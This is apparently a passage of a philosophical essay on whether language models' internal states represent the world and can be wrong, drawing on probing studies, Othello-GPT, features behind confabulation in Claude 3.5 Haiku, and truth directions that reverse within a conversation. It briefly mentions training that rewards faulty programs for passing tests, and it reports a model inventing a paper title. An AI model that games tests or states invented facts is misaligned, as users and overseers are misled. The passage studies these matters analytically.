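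Most automatic feedback is less direct. When a model writes computer programs, engineers can reward it if a program passes a set of tests. Running the tests doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, but a faulty program can still pass. A state that helped the model in training might have the content "this program works" or "this program will pass the tests". When a faulty program passes, only the second is true. If the model was rewarded for many such programs during training, the second content fits the history better. A frog that could live on lead pellets would raise the same doubt about whether its prey signal meant "food".

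Real-world feedback thus removes the problem specific to raters, but it still leaves the general problem of deciding which of several properties that occur together a state represents. It also affects the content only of states it helped to shape. Training a model to plan journeys might give it states about stations in Paris without changing the content of any states it uses for the French Revolution.

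### From content to belief, experience and moral status

Some of a model's states could have content without the model believing anything. Nerve endings in the cornea, for example, may signal that the eye is cooling, but they don't believe that it is. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they treat belief and desire as a further question because these also involve dispositions to act. They quote Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if the belief were true. On that account, a state can't be a belief unless the system also has desires.

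Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, provide some evidence of suitable behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that can break a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and change their approach when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to finish the task and believes that a certain file contains the fault.

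The user sets the agent's goal, and each session usually carries nothing over from earlier ones. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change a model's behaviour a great deal, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. In reply, they suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes output things it doesn't believe.

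If rewording a question is enough to replace one believer with another, as the reply about separate agents implies, the beliefs explain very little beyond a single exchange. The reply about a stable goal is more informative because it predicts that some internal state will stay the same while the model's answers change. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is still open.

Grace Helton argues that only something able to change its mind in response to strong evidence can have beliefs. A model with frozen weights may seem unable to do this, but Goldstein and Levinstein answer that its activations still respond to evidence in the prompt. If the prompt reports that France has moved its capital to Lyon, the model can give "Lyon" as the capital for the rest of the conversation. Someone with severe amnesia can likewise change their mind and lose the new belief an hour later.

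Belief doesn't require consciousness either. You still believe that Paris is in France during dreamless sleep. Some philosophers think that only a being capable of consciousness can have beliefs, but they need a separate argument for this, since none of the theories of content we have considered implies it.

Content matters more on *representational* theories of consciousness, on which the content of an experience determines what the experience is like. Dretske and Michael Tye both defended such theories in 1995. If they were right, we could learn much of what there is to know about any experience a state involves by finding out what the state represents. But neither thought that all content is conscious.

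For Dretske, the content of an experience comes from what a sensory system evolved to indicate, and the state must also supply information to a system that can form concepts. For Tye, the content must be available to affect beliefs and desires and must be *nonconceptual*, as when you see a shade of green you have no concept for. P seems a poor candidate on both theories, because it isn't part of an evolved sense and its content is much more like that of thinking about Paris than of seeing it.

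Goldstein and Levinstein note that on David Rosenthal's theory, experiences of colour form a network of similarities, with red closer to orange than to yellow. They think that a language model's states for colour words may form such a network too. But a book about colour can describe the same similarities. On Dretske's theory, the states would also need the job of indicating the colours of things, and training on text alone gives us little reason to expect that they have it.

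Other theories of consciousness require features that are not directly related to content. According to Millière and Buckner, these include feedback loops that maintain internal states and a "global workspace" that combines information from different parts of a system. They report broad agreement that current language models lack features that leading theories require, and note that some philosophers think only living things can be conscious. Someone could hold any of these views and still accept that P is about Paris.

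Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on one important view of moral status, we can harm something by frustrating its desires, though consciousness may also be necessary. On that view, a model's directive states matter more than its descriptive ones. But a signal can be directive without being a desire. For example, when a drug blocks the nerve signal that slows the heart, the directive isn't carried out, and any harm is to the patient rather than the nerve.

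## Evidence that a machine's internal states can be wrong

If training gives some of a network's internal states the function of matching something, researchers should be able to find cases where those states fail to match it. They have a big advantage over neuroscientists, because they can read every number inside a network, change any of them and run the same text again. But an activation on its own is no more right or wrong than the voltage of a nerve cell, so researchers need a test for when an activation counts as a mistake.

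### Three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

1. *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use.* The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

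One of her examples is BERT, a 2018 language model, trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. If it rejected "John danced waltzes across the room", a researcher might suggest that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT can wrongly represent a word as a verb.

Researchers test for information with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. They run many sentences through the network, record the activations at each word, and give the probe the right label for each. Goldstein and Levinstein connect this method with the philosophical tradition that explains representation by the carrying of information. The simplest kind of probe is *linear*, which means that it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an activation consisted of just two numbers, h₁ and h₂,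 and the probe had learned the rule

score = 2h₁ − h₂

where a positive score means "noun" and a negative score means "verb". If the activation at "waltzes" is (1, 3), the score is −1, so the probe classifies it as a verb.

A probe that does well on new sentences shows that the network's internal states contain the information, provided the probe isn't powerful enough to compute the answer itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested training the same kind of probe on random labels and distrusting it if it learns those too. Even a good probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

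To test for use, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and observe the output. In the example, they could move the activation to (1.4, 2.8), where the probe's score is zero and favors neither label. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, they could move the activation further, to (1.8, 2.6), where the score is +1 and the label is right. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented "waltzes" by Harding's definition.

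An intervention may also change properties other than its target. Suppose a probe for plurals uses the score h₁ + 2h₂. The score is 7 both before and after the correction, so the correction did not change that property. If the probe had used h₁ + h₂, the score would have risen from 4 to 4.4. Harding requires interventions to leave other properties roughly as they were, though researchers can check only some of them. If nobody can change one property without changing another, she allows that there may be no fact about which of the two the network represents.

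The test for misrepresentation relies on an existing standard, since the researcher supplies the correct label and the task determines what counts as better output. The test can also miss errors that cancel out. On a historical theory, the ants that wore stilts in both directions stored too short a distance on the way out, and got home because of a matching error on the way back. If someone had corrected only the stored distance, the ants would have walked past the nest, so by Harding's definition the stored distance was not a misrepresentation. She offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict conditions, so the case shows a limit of the test but doesn't refute her account.

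Others leave the third criterion out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, because it already requires that a belief-like state be accurate and that behaviour get worse as accuracy falls. Yetman's four conditions in *Representation in large language models* (2025) don't include it either. They are that a state carries information about something, that the system can exploit that information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and that the state is part of the mechanism behind the behaviour.

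Yetman writes "robust" rather than "successful" because someone who always reads a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map, even though they will reliably get lost. Taking the map away might even help them, so we can't always tell whether a map is being used by checking whether performance gets worse without it. We need the third criterion to explain what would make the map itself wrong, because Yetman's conditions don't cover that.

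### A board the network never saw

The best-known example of probing and intervention together uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line and turn them over. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, which they called Othello-GPT, on game transcripts that listed only the squares played, such as "E6". They did not give it the board, the disc colours or the rules.

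They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. The first version's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the second and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that the network hadn't memorised games, they trained it again on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its top predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

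Next, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares. Slightly more complex probes were wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the seventh of the network's eight layers. The same probes were wrong on about 26 per cent with an untrained network, so training had added most of the information.

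To test whether the network used the information the probe detected, the researchers changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as having the opposite colour. Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal. The next layer partly restored the original colour because it also drew on activations they hadn't changed, so they had to repeat the change layer by layer. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the network's predictions then changed to fit the altered board.

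Later work revised the account of what the network represents. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that it encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, and that a linear probe can read this easily. Some arithmetic explains why the earlier linear probes failed. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

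colour = m · t

where 1 is black and −1 is white. A linear probe can only use a score such as am + bt + c. For the two kinds of black disc, where m and t are equal, the scores add up to 2c, so c must be positive. For the two kinds of white disc the scores also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both demands.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from "mine" or "yours", so the activations carry information about both. The way the network uses this information favours reading the activations as "mine" and "yours", because a legal move has to trap the *opponent's* discs, whatever their colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes two steps: the network updates its record of the board, then uses the record to predict legal moves. These steps are a producer and a consumer in Millikan's sense. In *Revisiting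 the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

Suppose the disc on E6 belongs to the opponent, and researchers change the network's activations so that they encode it as the player's own. The network may then predict a move that is illegal in the actual game. If training preserved the network's record of the discs because it matched the board, the altered record is false. The experiments on monkeys and flies provide the same kind of evidence, because the animals' behaviour followed an altered signal instead of the world.

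Errors that the network makes by itself are harder to identify. When a probe gets a square wrong, the network may have recorded that square incorrectly, or the probe may have misread a correct record. A researcher could test this by taking a case where the network predicts an illegal move, correcting its record of one square and checking whether the prediction becomes legal. The version trained on championship games would supply plenty of cases.

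Even complete success here wouldn't settle the dispute about Paris in the previous section, because a record that perfectly fits a text about the capital of France can still be wrong if the text is wrong about France. This can't happen in the game, where the list of moves determines the position of every disc.

### A familiar name and an invented answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic found what may be a natural error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they looked for *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable. Because a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, they trained a more readable network, with 30 million features, to imitate part of the original model. They traced how these features affected one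 another on a particular prompt, then changed them in the original to check the results.

Researchers name a feature after whatever seems to activate it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an earlier Anthropic team's evidence for naming one feature "Golden Gate Bridge". The feature was *sensitive* to the bridge, since descriptions of the bridge in many languages activated it. It was also *specific*, since only the bridge produced its strongest activations. Finally, it affected the model's answers. When the team amplified the feature and someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model named the bridge.

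The feature behind the possible error affects whether the model answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it produced "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. Fine-tuning discourages such guesses. When the model was asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and gave no answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in a chat. Other features, labelled "known entity" and "known answer", suppress this group when someone asks about a person such as Michael Jordan. When the researchers switched these features on for a question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they turned them down for a question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain answer, such as "Hypothetical".

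The model also made a mistake without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model refused to answer. It also refused, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, and none of the "known answer" features was active in that case.

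On Millikan's theory, we can describe the Karpathy case as follows.

- *Vehicle.* The activity of the "known entity" and "known answer" features.
- *Producer.* The earlier processing that responds to the name.
- *Consumer.* The "can't answer" features, which lead to a refusal unless something suppresses them.
- *Content.* The model has the information to answer this question. This had to be the case for suppressing a refusal to lead to good answers during fine-tuning.
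- *Error.* The model had enough information to connect Karpathy with deep learning but apparently not enough to name one of his papers.
- *Effect.* The signal suppressed the refusal, and the model produced a plausible title.

The correctness condition is unusual because it concerns what the model itself can answer, so nobody needs to decide whether the signal is about the world or about people's beliefs.

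The case also meets Harding's criteria fairly well. The features are more active for people the model has information about, and turning them down made the answers about Jordan worse. Turning them down for Karpathy made the model refuse to answer instead of inventing something, which is an improvement if honesty counts as part of the task. But the researchers had to make large changes compared with the features' normal activity, so other properties may have changed too.

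On a rival reading, the features only signal "this name is familiar", which was true of Karpathy's name. The model's mistake was to treat a familiar name as a sign that it had the answer. The light at Three Mile Island raised the same problem, since it correctly indicated the power to the solenoid but wrongly indicated the state of the valve. Name familiarity and available answers are correlated because both depend on how much the training text contains about a person. If the name triggers the features, Neander's theory probably favours the familiarity reading.

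Experiments could help choose between the readings. Researchers could put the sentence "Michael Batkin plays tennis" in the prompt before asking which sport he plays. If the features became active, they would be responding to the available answer and not just to a familiar name. Researchers could also ask one question about Karpathy that the model can answer and one that it can't. If the features responded equally to both, they would seem to be about the person.

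The signal for Karpathy was weak, which suggests that it may have been accurate. The signal's strength might indicate how much information the model has about someone, so a weak signal would mean that it has a little. The fault would then lie in a consumer that drops its refusal too easily. The smoke-detector principle raises the same question of whether a signal is a false alarm or an accurate reading that leads to a cautious response.

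When the researchers switched the features on for Batkin, the name was unfamiliar and the model had no answer. The signal was therefore false whether it meant that the name was familiar or that the model had an answer, which makes this artificial error clearer than the natural one.

The features may have changed function during training. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), found similar features in a different model before its chat training. The same features could make the chat version refuse questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. They suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, its original function can't have been to suppress refusals. It may have been to control the retrieval of facts about a person, since the features affected the parts of the network that retrieve them. Like the penguin's wing, the features would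 then have a new function. On a theory that counts only recent selection, their content could have shifted from "familiar" to "answerable" during fine-tuning.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. Their prediction that activating the "unknown name" features would be enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan failed. Beckmann and Queloz add that researchers still dispute whether the most common technique for identifying features finds ones the model really has or sometimes picks up statistical artefacts.

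### Marking a statement as true

Some researchers have looked for a more general signal, a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Such a signal would mark statements as true, which is different from the signal itself being true.

| Statement in the text | How the state marks it | The state itself |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France" | True | Correct |
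| "Paris is the capital of France" | False | Incorrect |
| "Lyon is the capital of France" | True | Incorrect |
| "Lyon is the capital of France" | False | Correct |

A state can therefore be correct when it marks a false statement as false. To find an incorrect state, researchers need a case in which it marks a true statement as false or a false one as true, and a reason to think that its function is to mark truth.

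In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find such a direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They took yes/no questions and gave the model each one with both answers. The probe assigns a probability p₊ to the "yes" version and p₋ to the "no" version, and it learns by making this quantity small:

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from settling on ½ for both. A probe that gives 1 to every true version and 0 to every false one gets a perfect score of zero, but so does a probe that does the reverse. As with the fuel gauge with swapped wires, the formula doesn't distinguish perfect success from perfect failure.

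Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticised this and another early method in "Still no lie detector for language models". They found that probes which did well on simple statements often failed when the statements contained a "not". They also argued that many properties besides truth have the consistency the formula requires. For example, if most people believe a statement, they usually don't believe its negation.

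In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how stable these directions are. They trained linear probes on sixteen models to separate true statements from the rest. They then changed how they labelled statements that were neither true nor false, and measured how far the probe's dividing line moved. It moved most for statements about things they believed were absent from the training data, and less for claims from well-known fiction. They conclude that stability depends more on how familiar the subject is than on how the statement is worded.

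Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed that a direction can reverse within one conversation. They worked mainly with Gemma 3, a model from Google, in its version with 27 billion weights. They took questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, added "yes" or "no", and trained a linear probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then their *margin* is the sum over all questions of

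φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)

A positive margin means the factual answers score higher overall. In an empty conversation, the probe separated the answers cleanly. After the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the margin became negative on questions the probe hadn't seen in training.

The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, with the factual answers labelled as factual in each. This probe worked in both settings, but it too reversed in longer conversations. For questions about the subject of the conversation, the factual answers came to score lower than the others, while scores for general questions changed little. In one conversation, the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness.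 In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The researchers had taken these conversations from elsewhere and replayed them as if Gemma had produced the model's side.

The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | Accuracy in an empty conversation | Accuracy after the relevant conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
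| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The chakra conversation is the more useful example because the facts about consciousness are open to dispute. If the state's function is to mark facts, and after this conversation it marks a false answer about chakras as factual, then the state is false.

Lampinen and colleagues instead prefer to interpret the model's internal states as adapting to a role. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story had much less effect, even when it was about a conscious language model. If the content of the state is "this answer fits the present role", the state was correct throughout.

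Their main experiment can't show which of these interpretations is right, because it doesn't meet Harding's second criterion. They recorded the state after the model had received the answer, so they couldn't easily test whether the state affected which answer it gave. In a separate experiment, they altered activations before the answer, and in some conversations the same change had opposite effects at different points. So a direction that marks statements as true at the start of a conversation may not do so at the end. This problem seems unlikely to disappear as models get bigger, since within the Gemma 3 family the reversal was slight in the smallest model they tested and greatest in the largest.

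### Mixed content or a mistake?

If a direction fits the facts in one setting and the role in another, its content could be "factual or fitting the role", or it could be "factual" and the direction sometimes wrong. Steve Petersen and John Wentworth argue in a 2025 dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, that the problem of choosing between such readings affects much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks.

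Their example is a network with an activation vector for horses. When the network is shown a picture of a cow at night, it activates this vector and treats the picture as one of a horse. A researcher who lists everything that activates the vector will find horses and some cows, and may conclude that it stands for both. But the vector may stand only for horses, and the network may have misclassified the cow. Both descriptions fit the same list. This is the disjunction problem again, and Petersen and Wentworth think that researchers who rely on correlations haven't yet dealt with it. They suggest looking at training to find out what the vector was *optimised* to respond to. Wentworth isn't sure that this is the right theory of purpose, but points out that it at least allows for error, which correlations don't.

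A reader of the dialogue replied that the network's predictions can reveal the error. If the vector leads the network to predict brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" describes the vector accurately. If the vector leads it to predict a horse, and a torch then reveals a cow, the network was wrong, and we can identify the error without appealing to function.

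The reply identifies evidence that a list of correlations leaves out. Suppose the vector occurs with a horse 90 per cent of the time and with a cow 10 per cent of the time, in two different networks. When the vector occurs, network A gives horses a probability of 0.9, and network B gives them 0.99. With the loss measured as −log₂ p, the average losses are

A: 0.9 · 0.15 + 0.1 · 3.32 ≈ 0.47

B: 0.9 · 0.014 + 0.1 · 6.64 ≈ 0.68

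The vector's correlations with animals are the same in both networks, but B's predictions are overconfident. By the reader's test, the vector comes closer to meaning "horse or cow at night" in A and "horse" in B, where it is sometimes wrong.

But training lowers the loss, so it will tend to turn B into A. On the reader's test, the errors would then disappear, even though the vector still occurred with the same animals. A well-trained network would therefore have many mixed contents and few mistakes on this test.

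A theory based on training history gives a different result. Suppose horses and cows are equally common overall. Without the vector, the best prediction is then ½ for each, and the loss is always 1. In network A, the vector reduces the loss to 0.15 when there is a horse and raises it to 3.32 when there is a cow, so it lowers the average loss only because of the horses. If training preserved the vector for that reason, then on this theory its content is "horse", and it is false of the cow even though the network's predictions allow for such cases. For the same reason, the beaver's splash is false when a log causes it, even if the other beavers have adapted well to false alarms.

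A bad prediction also doesn't show that the vector is wrong, because later layers may misuse a right one. To find out, researchers would have to correct the vector and see whether the prediction improves. The reader also objected that we want perceptions to be right or wrong about things that never mattered to survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. Evolution may not have given anyone a signal with that function, but a person can acquire one through learning, and a model can acquire one through training on pictures of the sky.

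### Agreement between models

Another hope is to check models against one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as models improve, their internal organisation becomes more alike, even when some process pictures and others text. Their explanation, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, is that the models are all approaching the structure of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that similarity between models doesn't determine what any of them represents.

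Researchers measure the similarity by giving both models the same inputs. Within each model, they compare the activations for every pair of inputs. If the same pairs are alike in both models, the models are *aligned*. Suppose one model has the activation (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, and another model has the reverse. In both models, the dot product of two activations is 1 if the statements have the same truth value and −1 if they don't. The models are perfectly aligned by this measure, although a consumer that worked well in one would be wrong every time in the other.

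Landau and Keren's main argument is that alignment, like any correlation, does not solve the disjunction problem. Two models that learned from captions calling small foxes "cat" would both group foxes with cats. They would agree because their captions contained the same error.

Some of the alignment may be due to chance. Landau and Keren report a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When they controlled for this, many of the earlier effects disappeared, but some local similarities remained. Gröger and colleagues argue that these similarities support a more modest, "Aristotelian" hypothesis.

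Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state does for a particular task and which later parts of the network use it. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku did this on a small scale. The researchers traced what the model's response to Karpathy's name suppressed, and found a condition that the response could fail to match. Comparing the model with others might have shown only that they all respond to the name in a similar way.
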